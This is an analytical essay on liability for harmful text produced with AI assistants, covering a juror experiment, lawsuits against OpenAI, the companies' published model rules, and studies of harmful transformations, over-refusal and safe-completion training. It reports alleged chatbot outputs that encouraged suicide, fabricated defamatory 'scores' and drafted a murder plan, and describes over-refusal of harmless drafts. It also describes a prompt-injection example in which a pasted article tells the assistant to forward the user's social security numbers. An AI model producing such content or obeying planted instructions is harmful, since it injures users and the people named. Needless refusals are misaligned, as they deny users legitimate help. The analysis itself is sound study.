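Real verdict forms don't list the AI system, so a verdict doesn't show whether the jurors blamed it. Nguyen and colleagues examined this in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each participant judged two of four written cases, all involving a $100,000 loss.

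In one case, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback, and the system later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. In another, a fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to persuade her husband that she had been kidnapped. The others involved a weight-loss plan and an AI system that deleted a shop's records.

The experiment had three phases:

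- Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself.
- The researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person, and participants divided the fault again without it.
- Participants learned how their percentages would turn into money and divided the fault a third time, with a calculator showing the result. About a third of them learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability. The others learned one rule with a sharp cutoff, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability, alongside one of the gradual rules.

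Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. They blamed it in about 40 percent of judgments on the leaked novel but in fewer than 10 percent of those on the weight-loss plan, where a doctor had testified that the AI's diet was safe.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often moved some of its share to the user or the victim. Measured against the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI's share, this happened in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 percent). Only the user's share rose in 31 of them, only the victim's in 23, and both in 17. But this measure also counts people who scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent), the user or the victim received more than proportional scaling would have given them.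 The lower figure is better evidence that people turn against the user or the victim, while the higher one better reflects who ends up paying.

The answers of three participants who judged the leaked novel show how much money this can involve. All three began by assigning 10 percent of the fault to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. The first then gave the AI's whole share to the company, for a total of 55 percent. The second divided it among the other three in proportion to their shares, which left the company with 47 percent. The third lowered the company's share to 30 percent and raised the author's to 25. In a state with a 51 percent threshold for joint liability, and with an editor who had no money, the company would owe the author $90,000 under the first division, $47,000 under the second and $30,000 under the third.

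Courts avoid this problem when the worker is human. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint liability. If courts treated an assistant like an employee, they would add its share of the fault to the provider's.

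Learning the liability rules changed few judgments. After participants learned about a cutoff, 10 of 258 judgments moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn about it. No single rule had a statistically clear effect, but together the rules made findings on the victim's side of a cutoff 3.9 percentage points more common. Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant reduced a victim's share from 50 percent to 49, just enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10 percent to 51 after assuming that the company had promised to keep the novel safe, though the case description mentioned no such promise.

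The researchers propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, and think jurors would be unlikely to blame a faultless company just because it is rich. The evidence for that prediction is weak. Participants saw their earlier answers in each phase, which encourages consistency, and the researchers didn't tell them which defendant could pay, whereas real jurors can guess that OpenAI has more money than one of its users. The test of contributory negligence was especially weak, because only 23 percent of the relevant judgments began in the range where a participant might be tempted to help the victim recover damages.

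The harm was also unintentional in all four cases, and participants read a paragraph alone instead of hearing witnesses and deliberating with other jurors. None of the cases involved an assistant continuing a user's draft. A juror in Hale's case might blame the system more because it wrote the false sentence, or blame the user more for requesting it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Lawsuits over text written with a chatbot

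OpenAI faces many civil suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against it in a single week of October 2026. A few of the suits against the company involve text that ChatGPT allegedly helped someone write.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to help him draft a suicide note. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, describes the case as apparently the first to test whether a chatbot can be treated like a consumer product that caused an injury.

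OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The repeated referrals are good evidence that safeguards existed, but they would count for less if the chatbot also offered to write a suicide note.

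Here the user is also the person who died, so any share of fault that a jury assigns him reduces what his parents can recover. They can argue that the jury should assign him none, because some courts refuse to count self-harm against a patient when a hospital had taken on the duty of preventing it. A chatbot company would deny having taken on such a duty.

No court has decided whether the Raines' allegations are true. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits, including theirs, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge without deciding their merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion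 for that order, which described eight of the suits, five of them over deaths.

The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes a case much closer to the Hale draft. The plaintiff alleges that after she ended a relationship, her former boyfriend gave ChatGPT his one-sided account of it and received dozens of reports written like clinical assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 percent and her 26 percent. Several cited a "Clinical APA hybrid" style that doesn't exist. She says he sent this material to her family, friends and business contacts.

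If this is accurate, the software made his own accusations look authoritative. The reports would be extension, because numerical scores are new content. The complaint also describes a transformation, in which the man allegedly had ChatGPT convert a threatening message into Base64, a code that represents data as ordinary characters, before he sent it to Doe and her relatives. The conversion added nothing to the threat, but the provider had allegedly already been warned about him.

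According to Doe, OpenAI's automated system deactivated the user's account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company restored it the next day. She reported him in November. She says OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. The complaint cites the company's own usage policies, which prohibited harassment and defamation. Terms written to shift responsibility to the user can therefore help a plaintiff show that the company expected this kind of misuse.

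Doe doesn't have the full chat logs. She bases her account on the reports, the man's emails and his behaviour, so she can't yet show who proposed what. Four days after she sued, a judge issued a temporary order keeping his account blocked. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI also had to give her lawyers the logs by April 17, 2026. The order was not a finding that OpenAI was liable.

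She has sued for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices, but not for libel. One of her claims, negligent entrustment, normally applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person they know is unfit to have it. That claim depends more on OpenAI's decision to restore the account than on who wrote each sentence.

In another suit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to use against Doe if she proves that she warned the company, naming the man and describing what he was doing.

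In November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina also sued OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him and wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

### How much the user's initiative matters

A provider can always argue that the user started the text. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, negligence and wrongful death claims are likely to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

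The fact that the user started the text matters first in deciding which losses the assistant's words caused. Suppose Hale's manager would have suspended him for a month over the user's three original sentences, costing him $10,000, but fired him because the assistant added the claim about a theft in March, costing him another $90,000. The provider has a strong argument that it owes nothing towards the first $10,000, and the jury would divide only the remaining $90,000. If the manager would have fired him over the original sentences alone, the provider could argue that the assistant's addition made no difference.

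The provider may also argue that the user's free decision to send the message broke the chain of causation. American courts often reject that argument when the later act was foreseeable, so the provider should have a better chance if the user took a story and presented it as fact than if the user asked for details to support an accusation.

Each party's percentage of fault also depends on who introduced the false claim. A user who dictates a false claim should bear more of the fault than one who asks for a stronger letter and gets a false claim. If the assistant is the first to suggest inventing a witness, the provider's share should be higher still. Doe's case may depend on whether her former boyfriend asked for scores or ChatGPT supplied them unprompted, which the logs could show.

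Jurors consider more than which party was first. The second phase of the experiment compared pairs of parties who had both unintentionally contributed to a loss. In 84 percent of the pairs where one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm, participants gave that party at least as much fault as the other. A provider that could easily have stopped its model from inventing evidence might therefore receive a substantial share even though the user asked for it.

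The same person's initiative can have opposite effects in two suits. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, allowed the federal case to continue alongside the state one.

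Suppose each death caused a $100,000 loss and juries put 60 percent of the fault on Soelberg and 40 percent on OpenAI. In his mother's case, Soelberg is another wrongdoer, so her family could collect the full $100,000 from OpenAI under joint and several liability. In his own case, he is the victim, so his estate could collect at most $40,000, and nothing in a state that bars recovery by victims who bear half the fault or more.

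Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share of the damages. Not every state follows this rule. Where it applies, a jury could assign 90 percent of the fault to the user who blackmails Hale and 10 percent to a provider that had a duty to protect him, and Hale could collect all his damages from the provider.

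## What AI companies' rules say about continuing and editing a user's text

AI companies have to decide what their assistants should do with a draft like the accusation against Hale before any harm happens. OpenAI explains its choices in a long published document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains its own in one it calls a constitution. Neither document is law, but each company trains its models to follow its own, and a plaintiff can use a company's rules against it, as Jane Doe did with OpenAI's usage policies.

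### OpenAI's rule for supplied text

Under the first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the assistant was never to refuse to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied, even content that other rules barred the assistant from writing itself. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a German translation of a sentence asking how many milligrams of Ritalin it takes to get high. OpenAI wanted the assistant to translate the sentence, which is different from answering the question.

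The rule put the assistant in much the same position as Port Publications, the contract printer that had no duty to inspect what it printed. It was looser than *Maynard* in one respect, because under *Maynard* a printer that knew about a libel could still be liable for it. Read literally, the 2024 rule required the assistant to translate a user's blackmail threat to Hale into Spanish, even if the user admitted that Hale was innocent.

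In February 2025, OpenAI narrowed the rule to cover only limited transformations of text in the user's own input, such as translating, summarising, classifying, formatting and correcting grammar. The assistant was not allowed to fill in the missing parts of a dangerous text or refine its details. For example, if a user supplied half the instructions for a bomb, the assistant could summarise them but not complete them.

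This is close to the material contribution test, since a helper may change the wording as long as someone else supplied the harmful substance. OpenAI's 2025 rule was stricter about refinements. An assistant that made bomb instructions clearer by correcting a measurement would have broken it, but the gossip website in *Jones* kept its protection even though its owner's taunts made other people's posts more hurtful.

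The rule also depended on the category of content, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz described in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The only content OpenAI prohibited outright was sexual content involving minors, which the assistant could not transform even if the user supplied it. The assistant could transform "restricted" content supplied by the user, which included dangerous information and sensitive personal data.

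A false accusation of theft doesn't fit neatly into either category, so the assistant needed no special exception to correct the Hale draft. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) made helping the default. The assistant could turn down a request only if the "chain of command" called for it. This is the order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, the business deploying the model, and the user.

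That default applied to continuing the draft as well as correcting it. OpenAI had written the transformation rule for content that is dangerous or offensive in itself, so the rule did little to stop an assistant from inventing a theft in March. Any reason to refuse had to come from other rules, such as those on breaking the law or helping with wrongdoing. The transformation rule resembles the material contribution test used by American courts, but it did not cover the invented theft, which those courts would treat as the clearest example of a material contribution.

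### Whether transforming a text adds little risk

OpenAI justified the exception by saying that these transformations add little risk because the user already has the content. This is a good reason to let an assistant format or proofread dangerous information, since someone who has instructions for making a poison learns nothing new when the assistant corrects the punctuation. It is a weaker reason to let an assistant translate the instructions, because a translation lets a user who couldn't read the original follow them.

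OpenAI's reason is weaker still for messages to other people, because it concerns what the user learns, and most of the harm in defamation, fraud and blackmail comes from what somebody else reads. If Hale reads only Spanish, for example, the user's English threat can't frighten him until somebody translates it. The user learns nothing new from the translation, but it lets Hale understand the threat.

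A single rule for every kind of dangerous text also ignores how bad the result could be. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, objected that OpenAI had put information about catastrophic weapons and information about self-harm under one heading. It proposed separate rules because one needed to be much harder to get around. The same argument applies to the transformation rule, because a translation that slightly increases the chance of a mass poisoning is a worse risk than one that slightly increases the chance of a minor harm.

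### What counts as supplied

Users often paste in text that they didn't write and may not have read closely. In one of OpenAI's examples from October 2025, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward any matches to a stranger. OpenAI wanted the assistant to write the summary, point out the suspicious instruction and not act on it unless the user asked again. Pasted text is material for the assistant to work on, and a user who pastes it isn't asking the assistant to follow every instruction in it.

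In another example, a business has told its library assistant that it may output any book in full, and a user asks for the whole of *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*. OpenAI wanted the assistant to decline and offer a summary. The book's text would have come from the model, as the song lyrics did in the GEMA case. That differs from a request to check the spelling in a chapter the user has pasted in.

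OpenAI also considered users who accidentally leave out the word "not". When a user may have made such a mistake, the assistant should ask before doing anything that could cause harm. That one word can decide whether a sentence is libelous, as in the Ninth Circuit's example of the stolen artwork. If a user asks an assistant to proofread "Martin Hale did take the money, and I want to clear his name", the assistant should ask what the user meant, because a wrong guess could leave a false accusation in place or remove an accusation the user intended.

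### When the user states a purpose

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a separate rule on illicit behaviour. If a user stated or strongly implied a wrongful purpose, the assistant was to withhold help it would otherwise give, including improvements to a plan the user had supplied. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should explain how to tie shoelaces, but not to a user who adds that they need to chase an old lady and steal her purse.

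The rule resembles aiding and abetting, which also depends on what the helper knows about the wrongdoer's plan, but it is stricter. The assistant should refuse even if the user never commits the theft, no employee has read the message, and the help is as trivial as shoelace instructions, which a civil court would probably not call substantial assistance.

Refusing to help a thief tie their shoes protects almost nobody, because the thief can do it without an assistant. In the terms used for Glover's argument, *q* is close to 1. The refusal makes more sense on Kutz's account of complicity, under which it is wrong to join in a wrong even when joining makes no difference. OpenAI therefore gave low added risk as a reason to transform dangerous text, but told the assistant to refuse some help that adds almost no risk. The two rules are compatible only if a user's stated purpose overrides low added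 risk.

That would also be the sensible way to handle the blackmail threat. The transformation rule allowed translation, but the user had announced a crime that the translation would help carry out. If that rule took priority, anyone could get help with an openly criminal message by writing the first draft themselves.

In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a user who claims to run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the ideal response lists some. A shoplifter could make the same claim. In its 2024 commentary on this example, OpenAI suggested that a user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. That position is reasonable, and courts also treat deceived helpers more leniently. But it is also convenient for AI providers, because the shopkeeper may bear any part of the loss that the shoplifter doesn't repay.

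By October 2025 OpenAI had told its assistant to assume positive intent when a request was ambiguous. This rule resembles the duty in *Braun*, where the magazine had to act on what the advertisement itself revealed but did not have to investigate the advertiser. It is looser than English law, under which distributors must take reasonable care even if they have noticed nothing wrong.

OpenAI also barred the assistant from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by reporting a user to the authorities on its own initiative. The assistant could object to a request, as a conscientious employee might, while respecting the user's final decision. OpenAI does its own monitoring and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A demand for £500 would probably not meet that standard.

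### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published the eighth version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. A section called "Minimize harm" replaced "Stay in bounds", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the previous one. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, described "Stay in bounds" as covering all the reasons OpenAI intended its models to refuse.

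OpenAI moved and reworded many passages in the reorganisation, which could have changed the transformation rule, but it didn't announce a change to that rule. The October release note reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions new guidance on context, memory and human oversight, and adjustments to "some behavioral defaults". The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the rule survived, but the 2025 wording isn't a safe guide to exactly what OpenAI's models should now do with supplied text.

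Some of the new guidance applies directly to the Hale draft. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means both respecting firm limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. Foreseeability, a concept from negligence law, is a better test for accusations than a list of dangerous subjects, because anyone reading the user's request can foresee what might happen to Hale if the assistant invents evidence against him.

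Under the heading "Act with care", OpenAI also recognises that the model's work affects people who appear in it, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and asks the model to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. Hale is one of those people. An investigator writing a workplace complaint would normally separate what they saw from what they suspect, so an assistant following those norms could suggest that the user do the same. Following these norms is a looser requirement than a legal duty, because they differ between workplaces and Hale can't enforce them.

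According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version had already clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The user's statement "It was not the first time" is an unsupported premise in the ordinary sense of the words. An assistant could ask what happened on the earlier occasion before writing about it.

OpenAI still wants the user to decide what to send. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's example of a user who might later regret an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI worries that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would become paternalistic. That is a strong reason to let people send harsh but honest complaints. It has little bearing on invented evidence, because the main objection there is the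 harm to Hale, who has no say in the user's decision.

The model may also have memories of earlier conversations with the user, which the October version covers. OpenAI wants the model to distinguish what a user said from what it only inferred. If the user described the blackmail plan on Monday and asked for a translation on Tuesday, the model would have good reason to connect the two. But if the user had only complained about Hale on Monday, refusing the translation would mean guessing at their motives.

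Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The criticism applies to the older examples too. The answer is obvious when a purse thief wants help, but much less clear when a user wants an honest, unverified accusation to sound more certain.

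The examples matter because a model must apply the rules to drafts that nobody at OpenAI anticipated. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. She adds that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

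### The factors in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It sets a few absolute limits, mainly on catastrophic harms, and otherwise relies on Claude to weigh costs and benefits. It makes no general exception for text the user supplies. Claude has to assess both translating the accusation against Hale and inventing evidence for it, and it reaches different conclusions because the costs and benefits differ.

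Two of those considerations concern Claude's role. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what a user requests. It also regards harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that happens through someone else's free choice. To explain this, it compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

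Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how much difference Claude's help would make. The table applies these considerations to two versions of the request about Hale.

| Consideration | Translating the accusation | Inventing a theft in March | Closest legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user ask for it? | Yes | Yes, if the user asked for supporting details | Who created the false claim? The user's request doesn't excuse the helper, as Meta found in *Bouck* |
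| Does the harm depend on another person's choice? | Yes, the user has to send it | Yes | Did the user's act break the chain of causation? Courts often decide that it didn't if it was foreseeable |
| How likely is harm? | Unknown, since the accusation may be true | High, since the assistant has no evidence of a theft | P in Judge Hand's formula |
| How severe would it be? | Hale could lose his job | Hale could lose his job | L in the same formula |
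| How much difference does the help make? | Little, since other translation tools exist | Little, since the user could invent a theft | Would the harm have happened anyway? Courts give this less weight |

The constitution is less strict than the law in the last row. If Claude gave that consideration much weight, it would have a reason to help with almost any lie that is easy to make up. The likelihood of harm has to outweigh that consideration, and it clearly does for invented evidence.

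Anthropic also suggests that when a request's purpose is unclear, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the harm would be so great. It should help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer. This resembles the reasoning in *Eimann*, where the court considered what would happen to honest advertisers if magazines had to reject every ambiguous advertisement.

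Claude should translate a user's accusation against a colleague, even though some users who ask for this may know that their accusation is false. If 1,000 people asked and 50 of them were lying, refusing everyone would obstruct the 950 who believe what they wrote, and the 50 could use another translator.

Now suppose the same 1,000 people ask for details to support the accusation, without supplying any. Claude would have to make up evidence for all of them, including the 950 honest users, some of whom might not realise it was false. The proportion of liars therefore hardly affects whether Claude should comply. For this kind of extension, Anthropic's method gives a clearer result than OpenAI's presumption of good intent, which would spare the 950 suspicion but still leave them with false details.

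A stated purpose changes which people Claude has to imagine sending the request. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should help a user reset the password to an online bank account, but not a user who wants to get into their grandmother's account to steal her money, even though the instructions could be identical. As in OpenAI's shoelace example, a user who announces the crime should get less help than one who conceals it. Anthropic accepts that some users will lie, and holds that at least part of the responsibility for the harm then shifts to them.

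Anthropic also sees unhelpful answers as having real downsides, so it prefers partial help to outright refusal where possible. If Claude holds something back, it should say so and not present a deliberately weaker text as its best work. For the Hale draft, it could translate the three sentences, leave the supporting details blank and tell the user why. OpenAI has moved toward a similar approach with safe completions, a training method that rewards the most helpful reply within OpenAI's safety limits.

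Anthropic justifies its approach by arguing that rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and that training a model to follow a narrow rule rigidly could affect its character more widely. For example, a model trained to protect itself from criticism in one kind of case might learn to put self-protection first in others. OpenAI gives more weight to publishing standards that outsiders can examine. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the company's rules to the aim of AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

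Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's as concerned with character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. He regrets that OpenAI removed instructions such as "love humanity", which the company treated as matters of style. In practice, a user with a draft knows roughly what to expect from a fixed rule for translations, whereas a model that weighs the difference its help makes against the likely harm may treat two similar accusations differently. Courts can be similarly inconsistent about negligence, but a court has to give reasons and a losing party can appeal.

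### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have published less about text that users supply, and more of what they have published concerns fiction. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A blackmail letter written for a novel could qualify. The policy doesn't specify whether the exceptions are broader for editing a letter the novelist has already written than for writing a new one.

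The exception resembles the concern for lawful readers in *Smith v. California*, but it lets Google decide what counts as artistic. Public benefit is also an awkward standard for private writing, because a complaint about £140 missing from a staff fund matters a great deal to the person who lost the money but to almost nobody else.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models has stricter wording. It prohibits using the models to generate, promote or "further" defamatory content. Translating a libel for forty colleagues would further it, although under Section 230 a faithful translation probably wouldn't make the provider responsible. But Meta imposes the policy on users and developers, so it shifts responsibility to them more than it guides the model. Anyone can download a Llama model and run it on their own computer, where Meta can't see what they write.

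Meta's internal standards for its chatbot were much looser. Reuters obtained a copy in 2025 and reported that they allowed the chatbot to write an article falsely alleging that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a disclaimer that the claim was untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The disclaimer resembles the warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but the user can delete it before sharing the article.

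xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, published some of the standing instructions it gave the model in 2025. They told Grok not to help users who were *clearly* trying to commit crimes, and not to give overly realistic or specific help with crime in role-play or hypothetical questions. The first instruction is close to the standard in *Braun*, which required a clearly identifiable danger. The second is stricter, because it applies even when Grok has no reason to doubt that the user is writing fiction.

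Under the second instruction, Grok could write the novelist's blackmail letter as a threat between two invented characters, but it should leave out the real details that would make the letter usable against Hale. The same should apply whether the user asked for the whole letter or pasted in a draft and asked for the next paragraph.

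## What experiments show about assistants and the people who write with them

A model may not follow its company's published rules for user-supplied text, even if those rules are sensible. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle harmful text that comes with a harmless request. They used an uncensored model to write harmful texts, including threats, hateful posts and graphic descriptions of violence, and kept 1,357 of them. They gave each text to nine models with each of nine everyday instructions, then used OpenAI's moderation software to classify the roughly 110,000 replies as harmful or harmless.

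The table shows the average results for six of the instructions. The last column shows how closely the harmful replies followed the user's text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

| Instruction | Replies classified as harmful | Closeness to the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the text | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Summarise it | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Write a story from it | 32.5% | 4.8 |
| Polish it | 31.9% | 4.9 |
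| Extend it | 26.8% | 4.8 |
| Write new posts on its topic | 7.1% | 3.2 |

These figures count harmful replies, not refusals, so the much higher rate for processing harmful text than for writing it doesn't establish that models are more willing to process it. An accurate translation of a hateful post is itself hateful, but a model asked for new posts on the same topic can write something mild. The rates would therefore differ even if the models never refused anything. The researchers also didn't ask the models to write the original texts from scratch, so there is no direct request to compare with.

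A smaller follow-up comes closer to a fair comparison. The researchers gave six older models 94 hateful texts and asked for posts about an invented character, either using only the supplied text or also drawing on what the models had learned in training. This time people judged the replies. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful posts was 32 percentage points higher when it could use only the supplied text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 13 points higher. Two Llama models produced no harmful posts either way. The task was otherwise the same, so the result suggests that safety training has less effect on supplied text, although the models' own material may also have made the posts less hateful.

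The harmful extensions stayed close to the user's text, so the software may have been reacting mostly to what the user had written. The figure for extension therefore doesn't show how often models added harm of their own. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the test, had the lowest closeness score for extension (4.1), which suggests that it added more. It produced harmful extensions for 35 percent of the texts, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models aren't necessarily more cautious.

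Chu and colleagues treat every harmful reply as a failure, citing a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule on supplied text, many of the same translations would have been the right response. The 51 percent rate of harmful replies for translation is therefore too high by Chu and colleagues' standard but may be too low by OpenAI's.

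None of the ten categories of harmful text covered defamation or fraud. The category closest to the blackmail message was threatening harassment. For that category, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to an average of 4.6 of the nine instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo to 0.7. The original accusation against Hale, "Martin Hale is a thief", fits none of the categories because it is neither hateful nor violent.

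The researchers also told the six older models to check the hateful texts for safety before translating them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100 percent to 28 percent, and the other five models' rates fell below 5 percent. The models could evidently detect the hatred but often didn't act on it unless told to check. This makes it harder for a provider to say that its system couldn't detect an openly hateful text. The burden of the precaution, B in Judge Hand's formula, looks small if one added instruction prevents so many harmful translations. But the test didn't measure how many harmless texts the check would also have blocked.

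### Harmless text that models refuse

Researchers use the term over-refusal for cases where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes a way to generate test cases by adding violent-sounding words to harmless instructions, on the premise that such words easily trigger refusals. If they also do so in drafts, an assistant may refuse to help a crime novelist or a victim describing an assault, since neither can easily avoid violent words.

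It is unclear how often this happens to people with harmless drafts, because none of the studies cited here reports a refusal rate for honest complaints or fiction. Chu and colleagues asked for stories, but only ones based on harmful texts, so their results don't show how a model treats an ordinary novelist.

The form of a refusal also matters to these users. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 percent of the 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason used identical wording, an apology followed by a statement that it couldn't assist. Llama 3.1 models also had stock sentences. A user with an honest complaint can't tell from such a reply whether the problem is the accusation, the request for evidence or a single word. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, so the user can at least remove the problem and try again.

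### Training a model to judge its reply

In August 2025, OpenAI described safe completions, a training method meant to reduce both over-refusal and harmful answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI had previously trained models to comply fully with requests they classified as safe and refuse those they classified as unsafe. It illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, though answers to both would have been equally useful to a bomber.

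Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. The model then practises on further requests and receives a reward for each reply:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it complies with OpenAI's safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A serious violation makes s zero, so the reply earns nothing, however helpful it is. A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

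Suppose the user asks for the next two paragraphs about Hale. With invented scores, four possible replies might earn these rewards:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a theft in March | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Asks the manager to look into the fund and leaves a blank for the earlier occasion | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Does the same, but changes "only he had the key" to "only he could have taken it" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

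The third reply shows why this method suits a text that a model can partly continue. Whether "Write the next two paragraphs" is safe depends on what those paragraphs say, so a yes-or-no decision about the request would either allow the invented theft or block the whole complaint. One weakness, which the fourth reply shows, is that a slightly unfair accusation can score higher than a fair one if the user likes it more, because the reward multiplies the two scores.

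The grader also has to see the user's draft. "In March another £90 went missing" looks like any other sentence in a complaint, and the grader can tell that the user never mentioned it only by checking the draft. OpenAI's graders receive the user's prompt along with the reply, so they could check this, but the researchers didn't test whether they do.

Under the new method, the model should still politely refuse when a user clearly states a plan to cause harm, even if it could otherwise have given the information in general terms. It should therefore refuse the user who announced the blackmail plan rather than write a milder threat.

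Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of the same model that differed only in method. Safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's purpose was unclear, but made little difference to safety when the purpose was plainly harmless or malicious. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differed in many other ways.

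The new method also made failures less serious. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's.

The helpfulness results need more caution. On malicious requests, the version with safe-completion training scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. But the scale gave a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so a model could gain a point by adding such advice. Better evidence comes from outside reviewers, who compared replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 percent, with similar safety ratings.

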